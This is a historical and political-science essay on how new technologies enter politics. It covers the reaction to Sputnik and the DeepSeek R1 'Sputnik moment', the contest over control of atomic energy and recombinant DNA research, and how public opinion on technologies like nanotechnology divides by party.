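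Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, took a less openly partisan approach. But in a memorandum of 17 October, quoted in McDougall's *Shooting the Moon*, his aide George Reedy forecast that Sputnik, if Johnson used it well, would "blast the Republicans out of the water", unite the Democrats and make him president. The Democrats badly needed unity because desegregation had set their northern and southern members against each other. In the Space Settlement Institute's *George Reedy Interview* (1992), Reedy credits the idea to Charles Brewton, a former assistant to Senator Lister Hill. Brewton had driven Reedy into the Texas hills to make the case.

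It is less clear how much the memorandum influenced Johnson. Reedy remembered him as reluctant at first. Another aide, Glen Wilson, said that Johnson began planning an inquiry on the night of the launch. Johnson certainly received a Pentagon briefing on 9 October, eight days before Reedy wrote the memorandum. Both aides were recalling events they had taken part in. The memorandum is better evidence of how Democratic strategists saw the issue than of what made Johnson act.

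Symington wanted the full Armed Services Committee to investigate, but Johnson secured the hearings for a subcommittee he chaired. This also kept Symington, a rival for the 1960 presidential nomination, from taking the lead. The hearings opened on 25 November. Johnson avoided blaming Eisenhower directly, so that Symington and the Republicans who attacked Truman would look as if they were playing politics with national security. By January he had defined the problem more broadly, telling Democratic senators that whoever won the race for space would have "total control over the earth" and that the administration had made its decisions within the limits of the annual budget. The remedy that followed was more spending on space as well as missiles.

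### The Gaither report and the missile gap

In April 1957, six months before Sputnik, Eisenhower appointed the Gaither Committee to consider a proposal to spend $40 billion on nuclear shelters. The committee went well beyond its instructions and reviewed the country's whole nuclear defence. It assumed that the Soviet Union had already overtaken the United States in ICBMs and warned that American bombers might be almost completely vulnerable to a missile attack by 1959. It wanted to increase the first American ICBM force from 80 missiles to 600, and its most urgent measures would have cost $3–5 billion a year for five years.

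Eisenhower discussed the report with his National Security Council on 7 November and wondered aloud how long it would stay secret. In December the *Washington Post* published a summary, which said the country was in the gravest danger in its history. The president's own advisers seemed to have confirmed what his opponents had been saying. The historian David Snead points out that the committee never assessed how likely the Soviet Union was to risk an attack.

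Eisenhower had reason to doubt the committee's assumptions, because American U-2 spy planes had been photographing Soviet territory since 1956 and had found no preparations to deploy ICBMs. He would not say so in public because that would have exposed the flights. But he didn't have proof, since each flight covered a strip only about 125 miles wide. CIA (1975), the agency's study of its own estimates, describes a major "information gap" about Soviet missiles that lasted until late 1961.

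Meanwhile, the intelligence agencies had to guess. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) give the agencies' forecasts from the year before.

| Forecast made in 1960 | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961 | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1963 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Army and navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air force | 200 | 700 |

The air force, which was building America's ICBMs, expected four times as many Soviet ICBMs in 1961 as the army and navy did. Its analysts may have been sincere, but the highest forecast came from the service with the most to gain from it.

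During the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy accused the Republicans of allowing a "missile gap". The director of the CIA had briefed Kennedy and his running mate, Johnson, on the differing estimates in July, according to Military Wiki. The briefing doesn't show that Kennedy knew the charge was false, since even the lowest forecast implied a substantial Soviet force.

By September 1961 the missile gap favoured the United States. A new national estimate that month put the number of operational Soviet ICBMs at 10 to 25, and Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, says even that was an exaggeration. Another part of NASA's history notes that the Soviet Union only ever deployed four R-7s, the type of rocket that launched Sputnik, as ICBMs. It soon withdrew them because they took too long to prepare and were easy to attack.

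The campaign over missiles had already led Eisenhower to agree to about $2 billion of extra defence spending that he considered unnecessary. Rivalry between the services also became harder to control. The air force, army and navy were developing five long-range and intermediate-range missiles, not counting a later air force model, and Eisenhower had hoped to save money by cancelling the weaker projects. His critics said the rivalry had delayed American missiles, while he thought it had mainly made them expensive. After Sputnik, he could not cancel a missile without appearing to put the budget before the country's safety.

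### School aid under a defence label

Supporters of federal money for schools had been losing for longer than the critics of the defence budget. The Senate had passed aid bills in three successive Congresses, and all of them had died in the House of Representatives. Stewart McClure, the chief clerk of the Senate committee responsible for education, explains why in the Senate Historical Office's *The National Defense Education Act* (1983). He blamed the Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, for exploiting "Reds, race, and religion":

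- Reds: opponents said that federal money would bring federal control of what schools taught, and called it socialism.
- Race: when the House added a ban on discrimination to an aid bill, southern members would no longer support it.
- Religion: Catholics wanted a share for church schools, which many other supporters of public education would not accept.

McClure was a Democrat who obviously disliked the Chamber, so he may exaggerate its role. But Eisenhower's own proposals to build classrooms had run into the same trouble over desegregation in the two years before Sputnik.

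Soon after the launch, McClure wrote to his chairman, Lister Hill of Alabama, that this was the opportunity they had been waiting for. In the House, Carl Elliott, also of Alabama, was already holding hearings on education when he heard about the satellite. One of his staff recalled to WHYY, a public broadcaster, that Elliott told them to hurry back to Washington. The two committees worked on a bill together, and McClure named it the National Defense Education Act. He thought the title was "God-awful" but asked how anyone could attack it.

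The bill's sponsors relied on more than its title. The bill paid for science, mathematics and foreign languages and for help to individual students, but it left out general classroom construction, where the argument about segregated schools had been worst. The sponsors called eminent scientists as witnesses, and if an opponent mentioned socialism they could cite Edward Teller, the physicist known for the hydrogen bomb. They also gave up student scholarships when the House objected and voted to put the $120 million into loans instead. The rest of the bill then passed easily. McClure believed that Elliott had deliberately focused the opposition on the scholarships. A Republican staff member then proposed that anyone receiving money should swear a loyalty oath, and Hill accepted the proposal, hoping to remove the oath later.

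The administration had been moving in the same direction. Marion Folsom, the secretary responsible for education, recalled that he and Eisenhower had decided before Sputnik to shift their focus from building classrooms to science and mathematics, because they did not expect a construction bill to pass. Worry about Soviet schooling also predated Sputnik, and Bryn Mawr College's *Education in Crisis* reproduces a magazine article from November 1956 about a coming "brains race". Eisenhower sent Congress a four-year plan costing $1.6 billion in January 1958 and signed the act on 2 September, pleased that the scholarships had been dropped.

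### ARPA and NASA

The new space agencies drew less on earlier bills than the education act did. In February 1958 the Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) and put it in charge of all military space work, so that the services would stop competing over it. Their rivalry had, if anything, become worse by then. The navy's Vanguard had exploded on the launchpad in front of the press on 6 December, and eight weeks later the army's rocket launched the first American satellite, Explorer 1.

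The government had not yet decided who should run civilian space work. Two Democratic senators wanted to give it to the Atomic Energy Commission, itself the product of an earlier fight over civilian control, and two others wanted a new department of science. Eisenhower preferred to leave all space work with the Defense Department. James Killian, whom he had appointed science adviser after Sputnik, persuaded him to build on the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which had studied flight since 1915. That committee became the core of the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA). Johnson insisted on adding a council to advise the president on space, and Eisenhower gave way to get the bill passed. Both houses approved it unanimously.

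Historians and participants disagree about whose achievement this was. Reedy considered the law one of the few major ones of the century that Congress had initiated. In *Eisenhower's Parallel Track*, Shanahan (2014) argues that Eisenhower's space policy was not a reaction to Sputnik. He has a good case on reconnaissance, since the air force was already working on a spy satellite and the administration privately welcomed the useful precedent set when no country protested Sputnik passing overhead. His case is weaker for NASA, because Eisenhower was still arguing against a separate civilian agency in February 1958.

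### How far existing politics absorbed Sputnik

The three tests of absorption give different results. The evidence is poor on the loyalty test, which is whether party predicts people's reactions better than before. In Robinson's survey, 39% thought that Eisenhower had failed to provide leadership, and *Eisenhower for Our Time* reports that 54% of these critics were Democrats and 33% Republicans. These percentages show the party makeup of the critics, not the share of each party that was critical. Democrats outnumbered Republicans by about three to two in surveys at the time, so the critics were not very different from the electorate. There is also no comparable survey from before the launch to show a change. More people blamed science teaching (69%) or national complacency (67%) than blamed the president.

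Sputnik clearly passes the agenda test on school aid and defence spending, because people were fighting over both before the launch. NASA is a weaker case because, although its staff and laboratories came from an older organisation, there had been no long campaign for a civilian space agency.

Whether the existing political camps held after Sputnik depended on the issue. On missiles, Democrats who had attacked Eisenhower's defence budgets attacked them again. On education, the old sides broke up. Southern Democrats wrote the bill, the Republican president supported a version of it, and the House, which had blocked earlier education bills, passed it.

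Sputnik was therefore more than an excuse for what politicians already wanted. School aid had failed for years with much the same supporters, but passed within eleven months of the launch. Four days after the launch, Eisenhower asked for the army's rocket to be made ready, although officials had turned down von Braun's earlier offers. Members of both parties wanted to be seen helping the country catch up, and the two most lasting laws were the ones that did not set the parties against each other. Older disputes still decided much of what the laws contained, from the loans to the loyalty oath. On missiles, where the parties competed to assign blame, the country spent money to close a gap that did not exist.

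None of this required a frightened public. Politicians needed only to believe that voters were alarmed, or that their opponents could make them so.

### DeepSeek's "Sputnik moment"

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that came close to the best American reasoning models on several tests. Anyone could download it, and DeepSeek had reported spending less than $6 million on computing for the final training run of its base model. On 26 January the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The next day the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and President Donald Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

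Andreessen had long opposed regulation of AI, and the comparison suited his argument that the United States should build faster. Others drew their own conclusions from the same model. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to rescind the previous administration's executive order on AI, which he had done the day the model came out. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which also gave its models away, saw a victory for open models over proprietary ones. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had supported limits on selling advanced chips to China and argued that DeepSeek made them more important. In March, OpenAI cited DeepSeek when it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and freedom to train on copyrighted material.

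When Sputnik flew in 1957, Eisenhower had been in office for almost five years and his opponents controlled Congress. Trump, by contrast, had been back in office for a week when DeepSeek alarmed investors, so Democrats could hardly blame him, and both parties already wanted to stay ahead of China.

Most of the policy that followed was already under way. On 23 January, before the panic, Trump had ordered his staff to write a plan for American leadership in AI. The plan they published in July favoured less regulation, more data centres and more exports of American AI. Several states and federal agencies banned DeepSeek's app from government devices. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to end almost all cooperation with China on AI, but it did not pass. Congress created nothing comparable to NASA or the National Defense Education Act.

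Chip exports were the most contested question. In April the administration required a licence for sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits, and in July it agreed to let the sales resume. Supporters of the limits said DeepSeek would have done even better with more American chips. Opponents said the limits were not working, because a Chinese company had produced R1 despite them.

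## How institutions fight over who controls a new technology

Before Congress created NASA in 1958, politicians had proposed three other organisations to run the civilian space programme. Most new technologies raise the same question of who should be in charge, because they lack the policy subsystem of officials, interest groups and experts that an established subject has. Several existing bodies can therefore plausibly claim control.

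Institutions competing to control a new technology tend to define it as the kind of problem they already handle. In 1945 army officers saw atomic energy as a weapon to keep secret, many physicists saw it as a field of research that secrecy would stifle, and diplomats saw it as a subject for a treaty. All three descriptions were accurate, but each implied that a different body should take control. An argument over how to define a technology can therefore also be an argument over who will have the budget, staff and veto power.

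People who expect to lose before one body often try another. Political scientists call this venue shopping, which Pralle (2003), in *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, describes as finding the decision setting with the best prospects for one's goals. The venue may be a congressional committee, a court, a city council or an international organisation. Venue shopping is easier with a new technology because there is no settled practice. The risk is that the technology can become part of the venue's existing disputes.

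### The War Department's bill

The War Department began planning for control of atomic energy before the public knew about the bomb. In May 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, set up a committee to advise President Truman on atomic weapons. Its members were already working on a peacetime law, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. On 3 October, two months after Hiroshima, Truman urged Congress to pass the resulting bill, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson had introduced.

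The May-Johnson bill would have given a commission sole custody of the country's atomic materials, plants, patents and technical information. Military officers could have held its most powerful posts in some circumstances, and anyone who shared information without permission risked a $100,000 fine and years in prison. May, who chaired the House committee on military affairs, allowed one day of public hearings. The witnesses included General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime Manhattan Project that built the bomb.

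Scientists disagreed about the bill. J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, three of the project's most famous physicists, thought it acceptable, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Many of their colleagues in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, objected that it would extend wartime military control into peacetime. Leo Szilard, Edward Condon and others went to Washington to lobby against it. The campaigners founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had a small office and one secretary, and gained the support of groups as different as the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions. May gave them a second day of hearings.

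The National WWII Museum concludes that the public generally supported the scientists. Its evidence is mostly the list of organisations that joined them, but members of a women's club or a union may not have followed a dispute over how to staff a commission. Regardless of public opinion, the scientists had the advantage of understanding the subject when almost nobody in Congress did.

The campaign succeeded partly because atomic energy moved from a committee that dealt with the armed forces to a new special committee in the Senate. Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator from Michigan, held up the May-Johnson bill with a parliamentary manoeuvre. He failed to get the joint committee of both houses he wanted, but Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, persuaded the Senate to create the special committee and became its chairman. Condon, who had attacked the bill and opposed military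 control, became its scientific adviser, and the senators spent much of November and December learning physics. Truman withdrew his support for the bill.

### What the army recovered

McMahon introduced his own bill on 20 December 1945. Under it, five full-time civilian commissioners would control the production of nuclear material and keep the bombs in civilian custody. According to Atomic Archive, Groves objected to nearly all of this. He thought the security provisions were weak, and that more eminent people would serve if the work were part-time.

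In February 1946 newspapers reported that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had been after atomic secrets, which made it easier to argue for military involvement. Groves persuaded Vandenberg to propose an amendment that created what became the Military Liaison Committee. The final law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep this committee informed and allowed the committee to make recommendations, but gave it no final authority (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016)). The House went further and voted to put a military representative on the commission itself, but Time reported that the senators, led by Vandenberg, refused and the House gave way. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

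The question of who should run atomic energy became part of an older institutional rivalry between civilians and soldiers, who had argued about authority throughout the war. The dispute did not follow party lines. May, Johnson and McMahon were all Democrats, and the Republican who had obtained a formal role for the military then defended an all-civilian commission against a House with a Democratic majority.

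It is harder to say who won. The National WWII Museum credits the scientists with relaxing the restrictions on sharing knowledge, and the new Atomic Energy Commission did give universities access to reactors and accelerators they could not have afforded. But Congress also added strict secrecy rules, which ended most atomic cooperation even with Britain, a partner in building the bomb. By the summer of 1947, the commission's main tasks included maintaining a steady supply of material for weapons and expanding weapons research at Los Alamos. Civilians were in charge, as the scientists had wanted, but much of their work still followed the army's view of atomic energy as a weapon to be guarded.

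### The Baruch Plan

Many of the same scientists also wanted international control. In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, with consultants led by David Lilienthal, published a plan for it. They argued that inspection alone would not work, because a uranium plant that supplies a power station can also supply a bomb, and inspectors would have to guess its owner's intentions. The Acheson-Lilienthal report therefore proposed that an international authority own or manage the dangerous activities itself. Any uranium plant in national hands would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

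Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present an American plan to the United Nations. On 14 June 1946 Baruch proposed an international authority much like the one in the report, but added that violators must always be punished and that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then agree on controls. The Soviet Union also refused to give up the veto.

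Each government asked what its position would be if the other stopped cooperating halfway. Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would give up its bombs before it could check whether anyone else was making them. In December the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was useless without Soviet agreement.

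Neither side seems to have expected much from the negotiations. Lilienthal wrote in his diary that, according to Oppenheimer, Baruch and his staff had no hope of an agreement and talked about "preparing the American people for a refusal by Russia". Graham (1989) quotes this passage in *The Politics of Failure*, a study of more than 500 opinion surveys. He argues that public opinion and British pressure pushed a reluctant administration into negotiations, which it then conducted very visibly but without seriously trying to reach an agreement. He may be right about Washington, but a more generous offer would probably have failed too. The previous August, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, and he was unlikely to let foreign inspectors see it.

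The proposal had become part of the rivalry between states. Americans already distrusted the Soviet Union, and their distrust grew during the talks. In the surveys that Graham collected, an average of 48% of Americans expected Soviet cooperation after the war between July 1942 and September 1945. The average fell to 37% from October 1945 to the end of 1946, and to 22% from February 1947 until the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. The failed talks were only one reason for the fall, along with disputes over eastern Europe, Greece and Germany.

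### What Americans thought before and after Bikini

In July 1946, just after Baruch's speech, the US armed forces exploded two atomic bombs among a fleet of unwanted warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. American Heritage (1996) calls these the world's first public atomic tests. Not everybody regarded them as research. The National Security Archive (2016) quotes a remark to a scientist that their purpose was "to frighten the Soviets", who were "not afraid".

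The Social Science Research Council, an American research body, used the tests to study how the public reacted to the bomb. It planned surveys for June and August, each combining a poll, which could reach many people with fixed questions, and a smaller set of intensive interviews, which recorded people's reasoning. The full report was *Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs* (Crutchfield, Campbell and colleagues, 1947). Leonard Cottrell, who chaired the planning committee, and Sylvia Eberhart turned it into a book, *American opinion on world affairs in the atomic age* (1948).

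In interviews reported by Eberhart (1947), 98% of adults had heard of the atomic bomb, but half said they were not at all worried about it and only a quarter said they were. Only one in seven of the unworried gave a reason that suggested they thought the bomb harmless. Most said that worrying was pointless, that they were busy, or that the problem belonged to someone else. One accepted that the bomb could destroy cities but added, "I let the government worry about it."

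The explosions did little to change public opinion. People were surprised that so many of the ships stayed afloat, but according to Eberhart they still thought the bomb was unlike any other weapon. Graham reprints questions about the atomic secret from a poll taken in the same two months. The figures below are percentages of all respondents.

| When other countries will know how to make atomic bombs | June 1946 | August 1946 |
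| --- | --- | --- |
| They already know | 60% | 56% |
| Soon, or within two years | 11% | 12% |
| In three to five years | 10% | 10% |
| In six years or more | 7% | 7% |
| No opinion on how long | 12% | 15% |

No answer changed by more than four points, which could be sampling error. The Baruch Plan was in the news over the same weeks, so the effects of the plan and the Bikini tests might have cancelled each other out. A simpler explanation is that people had already learned from Hiroshima what the bomb could do, and the tests added little.

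People knew far more about the explosions than about the politics. In a Minnesota poll that July, 94% had heard of the Bikini test. In a national poll the same month, only 29% had heard or read anything about Baruch's plan. A third of the people in Eberhart's survey could not name even a vague purpose for the United Nations, such as working for peace.

Opinion on control depended heavily on how pollsters described it. In March 1946, 75% of Americans wanted international teams that could search any property in any country for atomic bombs, and 72% wanted a law against any country making them. Yet a month later, 68% wanted the United States to keep the secret of making the bomb, and only 25% would put it under the UN Security Council. Eberhart's interviewers asked about UN control only if people had some idea what the UN was, and most of these people still thought UN control meant giving the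 secret away to foreigners. Many of them had just said that other countries would soon have the bomb anyway. Graham thinks the opponents of international control understood this better than its supporters, who never found a way to separate control from sharing the secret.

He also found that opinion on the subject differed little by party or region. The parties had not taken opposing positions for voters to copy, and Democrats and Republicans were both suspicious of the Soviet Union. A researcher who surveyed only for partisan differences would have missed the most important conflict.

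Eberhart expected people to react strongly if the danger ever became immediate. The Soviet test of 1949 provided a partial check on this prediction. The share of people who accepted international control if it meant destroying America's bombs rose from 40% in October 1947 to 57% in October 1949, just after Truman announced the Soviet test. But the pollsters added to the second question that all other countries would have to destroy their bombs too, which makes the offer more attractive and could account for much of the rise.

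### Biologists define their own problem

The first people to raise the alarm about recombinant DNA were the researchers who wanted to use it. In 1973 the biochemists Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen showed that they could join DNA from different sources and have bacteria copy it. Laboratories did this work in *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Some biologists worried that a strain carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus might escape and infect people.

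In July 1974 eleven scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or put DNA from animal viruses into them. They could not enforce this moratorium, but their colleagues seem to have observed it. The signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the agency that funds most American biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee.

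In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Physical containment meant better-sealed laboratories, and biological containment meant weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The participants resisted some of the restrictions until lawyers at the meeting explained that researchers and universities could be sued if someone fell ill. They also understood that politicians might write the rules if scientists could not agree on their own.

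NIH turned the agreement into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, and prohibited some experiments. Researchers with NIH funding could lose their grants for breaking the guidelines, but company laboratories could ignore them. NIH oversight suited the biologists because the agency knew the science and wanted the research to continue. The same agency now both funded the work and policed it, as the Atomic Energy Commission had done with nuclear power.

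### The quarrel in Cambridge

Biologists who had lost the argument inside their profession looked for support outside it. Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for experiments at the second-highest level of physical containment. Two Harvard biologists, Ruth Hubbard and her husband George Wald, a Nobel laureate, opposed it. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, became their ally.

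Vellucci had been fighting Harvard for decades. The university paid no property tax on much of the land it occupied, and in the 1950s he had suggested turning Harvard Yard, the centre of its campus, into a car park. The city council held its first hearing on 23 June 1976, the day NIH issued its guidelines. Scientists expected to discuss containment, but councillors also asked who had given the university permission to take risks with its neighbours. At a second hearing in July, the council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, and it later extended the halt.

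The dispute over recombinant DNA research in Cambridge had become bound up with the town's old resentment of the university, but that resentment did not determine the outcome. The city set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, whose eight citizen members included a former mayor in the heating-oil business, a nun who worked as a nurse, a doctor and an engineer. None worked with recombinant DNA. They spent months questioning scientists on both sides, and in January 1977 they unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules and some stricter local ones. The city council passed these recommendations into law in February.

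The board's success is the best evidence that lay people can handle a technical dispute of this kind, but its conditions were unusually good. The members had one decision to make, several months to make it, and experts from both sides nearby. They could also compromise by permitting the work with added precautions. A board asked whether anyone should ever alter human genes would not have had such an easy compromise.

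### Why Congress passed nothing

Other towns and a few states began to write their own rules, and many scientists who disliked regulation now asked for a federal law, hoping it would preempt (override) state and local ones. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an independent national commission and would have let local governments set stricter standards. Representative Paul Rogers, who chaired the House subcommittee on health, preferred to leave regulation with the federal health department and to limit local rules.

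While Congress debated these bills, the danger began to look smaller. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, and Cohen argued that bacteria exchange DNA in nature anyway. The American Society for Microbiology and several universities lobbied hard against Kennedy's commission. In September Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill, and a milder House bill died in 1978. At the end of that year NIH relaxed its guidelines and put more people from outside science on its advisory committee.

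The scientists' lobbying mattered, but so did the lack of any injury. When Kennedy raised the possibility of an epidemic, his opponents could reply that several years of experiments had made nobody ill. NIH's rules had also made the issue somewhat less urgent, since most researchers were already following them.

The dispute never became a lasting division between the parties, although it involved a university, possible danger to families and federal regulation, all of which could have divided them. Kennedy, Rogers and Vellucci were all Democrats, as were many of the scientists on both sides. President Jimmy Carter's Democratic administration also supported legislation, which gave Republicans something to oppose, but their leaders did not make it a cause. Without clear signals from party leaders, voters had no party position to adopt. The dispute also had no obvious connection to the parties'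 existing disagreements. Environmental groups saw a risk to public health, but the research promised medicines, and in 1977 there was hardly a biotechnology industry for one party to defend and the other to attack.

No series of polls like Graham's exists to confirm this, so the evidence is mainly how politicians behaved. Later disputes over genetically modified crops and embryo research did attract organised political opposition, which suggests that the technology could be drawn into party conflict. By then it had commercial products and touched on older arguments about food and abortion.

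### What Asilomar left out

Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and then to lift it. Later critics, including the historian Susan Wright and Sheldon Krimsky, a member of the Cambridge board, objected to the agenda as well as the choice of participants. The organisers of Asilomar had excluded biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. That left the question of how to prevent laboratory accidents, on which biologists were the natural authorities, and the obvious solution was better laboratories.

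Berg replied that altering plants, animals and people was still far off in 1975, while researchers needed to know whether they could safely resume their experiments. Four days were barely enough to settle that question. A meeting on the whole future of genetics would probably have agreed on nothing, and the moratorium might have collapsed without any rules to replace it.

This is a good defence of the agenda for one meeting, but it justifies what followed less well. NIH's guidelines kept the narrow definition, so for several years no public body had the job of considering the issues it left out. A presidential commission reported on human genetic engineering in 1982, but it could only advise. Commercial ownership was already an issue by the time of the conference, since Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique three months earlier, in November 1974.

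### Why the two arrangements lasted differently

In both cases, those who acted first had a lasting influence, even after they lost control of the process. Moving the decisions to a new venue changed who made them more than how those people understood the problem. The War Department's bill failed, but much of its secrecy survived in McMahon's. The biologists could not keep city halls and Congress from taking up recombinant DNA, but the Cambridge board still treated it as a problem of containment, as the biologists had.

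The conflicts that absorbed recombinant DNA and the atomic bomb differed greatly in size. Cambridge's resentment of Harvard affected one city, and the council could satisfy it with a review board and some extra safety rules. American and Soviet negotiators had no comparable way to reassure each other, because any concession might have led their country to lose a war. The bomb was also useful to governments because it was dangerous, whereas nobody in the recombinant DNA dispute wanted the hazard itself, so both sides could accept precautions.

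Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The NIH guidelines began with less legal force but are still in use, as is a version of the Cambridge ordinance. The guidelines lasted partly because NIH could loosen them whenever the evidence changed, without asking Congress. The commission was required by statute to make weapons and, from 1954, also to promote a private nuclear industry while regulating it. These duties conflicted, and only another statute could separate them.

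## How public opinion on a new technology divides by party

Covid-19 divided American Democrats and Republicans within weeks of reaching the country, and the vaccines later did too, but neither atomic energy nor recombinant DNA divided them for long. Danger alone can't explain the difference, because the atomic bomb was far more dangerous than a vaccine. Researchers have three main explanations for why people divide by party over a new subject: they follow their party's leaders, they believe what suits their values, or they have different interests and trust different institutions.

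### What each explanation predicts

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), Zaller described how people answer survey questions. They first receive political messages, and people who follow politics receive more. They accept a message unless they notice that it conflicts with their loyalties, and noticing also takes some knowledge of politics. When a pollster calls, they answer from whichever accepted messages come to mind. So the people who follow politics most closely should be the most united when party leaders agree and the most divided when those leaders disagree.

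In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used repeated surveys of the same people to test whether voters choose politicians who share their views or adopt the views of politicians they already like. He concluded that voters mostly adopt the politicians' views. If he is right, the public should divide after its leaders do, and supporters should follow a leader who changes position. In *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* (2020), Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues note that cues from politicians matter most on new and difficult subjects that people know only from the news, and most new technologies fit that description.

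The law professor Dan Kahan thought that values mattered more than leaders. According to his theory of cultural cognition, people judge a risk by what it would mean for the kind of society they want. *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* describes values as "cognitively prior to facts". Kahan and his colleagues place people on two scales. Individualists want markets and private choices left alone, while communitarians put collective needs first. Hierarchs respect established authority, while egalitarians resent the inequality they associate with industry. The theory predicts that individualists and hierarchs will tend to dismiss the dangers of a technology, because accepting them would justify restricting business or criticising those in charge, and that communitarians and egalitarians will tend to believe in those dangers. On this theory, information can divide people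 even when no politician is involved.

A simpler explanation is that supporters of different parties have different interests. An old person with weak lungs has more to gain from a vaccine than a healthy student, and a restaurant owner loses more from a lockdown than an office worker. If such differences cause the party gap, it should shrink when researchers compare people in similar circumstances. Differences in trust could also contribute to the gap, since someone who distrusts drug companies has reason to doubt their products. But the parties' reversal on telephone surveillance after 2006 suggests that trust depends partly on party itself.

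### The nanotechnology experiment

Nanotechnology is the making of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules. In polls from the mid-2000s, the few people who knew about it mostly liked it, so some researchers expected others to like it too once they learned more. Braman, Kahan and colleagues tested this in December 2006 on 1,862 American adults from an online panel. They reported the results in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008) and published the final version as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009).

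About 1,500 of the participants read only a short, neutral definition. About 350 also read two paragraphs in random order, one on possible benefits, such as lighter products, better medical treatment and cheaper energy, and one on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles and invisible devices that could spy on people. Everyone then answered on a four-point scale, from 1 (the risks greatly outweigh the benefits) to 4 (the benefits greatly outweigh the risks). Because the groups were separate, nobody could change an earlier answer just to look open-minded.

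| Average rating (higher is more favourable) | Definition only | With risks and benefits | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 | +0.11 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 | −0.16 |
| Hierarchs | 2.64 | 2.72 | +0.08 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 | −0.09 |
| Conservatives | 2.66 | 2.71 | +0.05 |
| Liberals | 2.78 | 2.62 | −0.16 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 | +0.08 |
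| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 | −0.04 |

Individualists and communitarians gave similar ratings without balanced information but different ratings with it, though the average rating hardly changed. This division appeared without party leaders telling them what to think.

The effect was small, however. The gap between individualists and communitarians changed by 0.27 points on a scale spanning three points. The result for hierarchs and egalitarians was weaker still and met only a lenient standard of statistical significance. The gap between liberals and conservatives stayed about the same size, but liberals became the less favourable side. Republicans and Democrats gave identical ratings without the information and were 0.12 points apart with it, a change that was not statistically significant. The informed group had only about 350 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real party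 effect of that size.

The experiment also gave reason to doubt that knowing about a technology makes people favour it. Among participants who had read only the definition, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, against 47% of the others. But the familiar group was also less worried about guns, mad cow disease, nuclear power and pornography, which learning about nanotechnology can't have caused. The more likely explanation is that people who worry less about risk in general are also more likely to read about new technology.

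Pew Charitable Trusts (2009) reports that about 80% of participants had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet 90% gave an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Kahan took this as evidence of a rapid emotional reaction, but it may only show that people usually choose an answer when a survey gives them four options.

### Why nanotechnology never became a party issue

Braman and colleagues warned that nanotechnology could become politically divisive, as nuclear power had, although they did not think this inevitable. No such divide emerged. President Bill Clinton, a Democrat, started a national research programme in 2000, and his Republican successor, George W. Bush, signed a law continuing it in 2003. Both parties were funding the research, so neither had much reason to attack it.

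There was also no shock large enough to make them reconsider. In 2006 about a hundred people in Germany reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. The incident might have become the nanotechnology industry's Three Mile Island, but investigators found that the spray contained no nanoparticles. Nanotechnology was "unknown" in Slovic's sense, which should have made it alarming, but hardly anyone was thinking about it.

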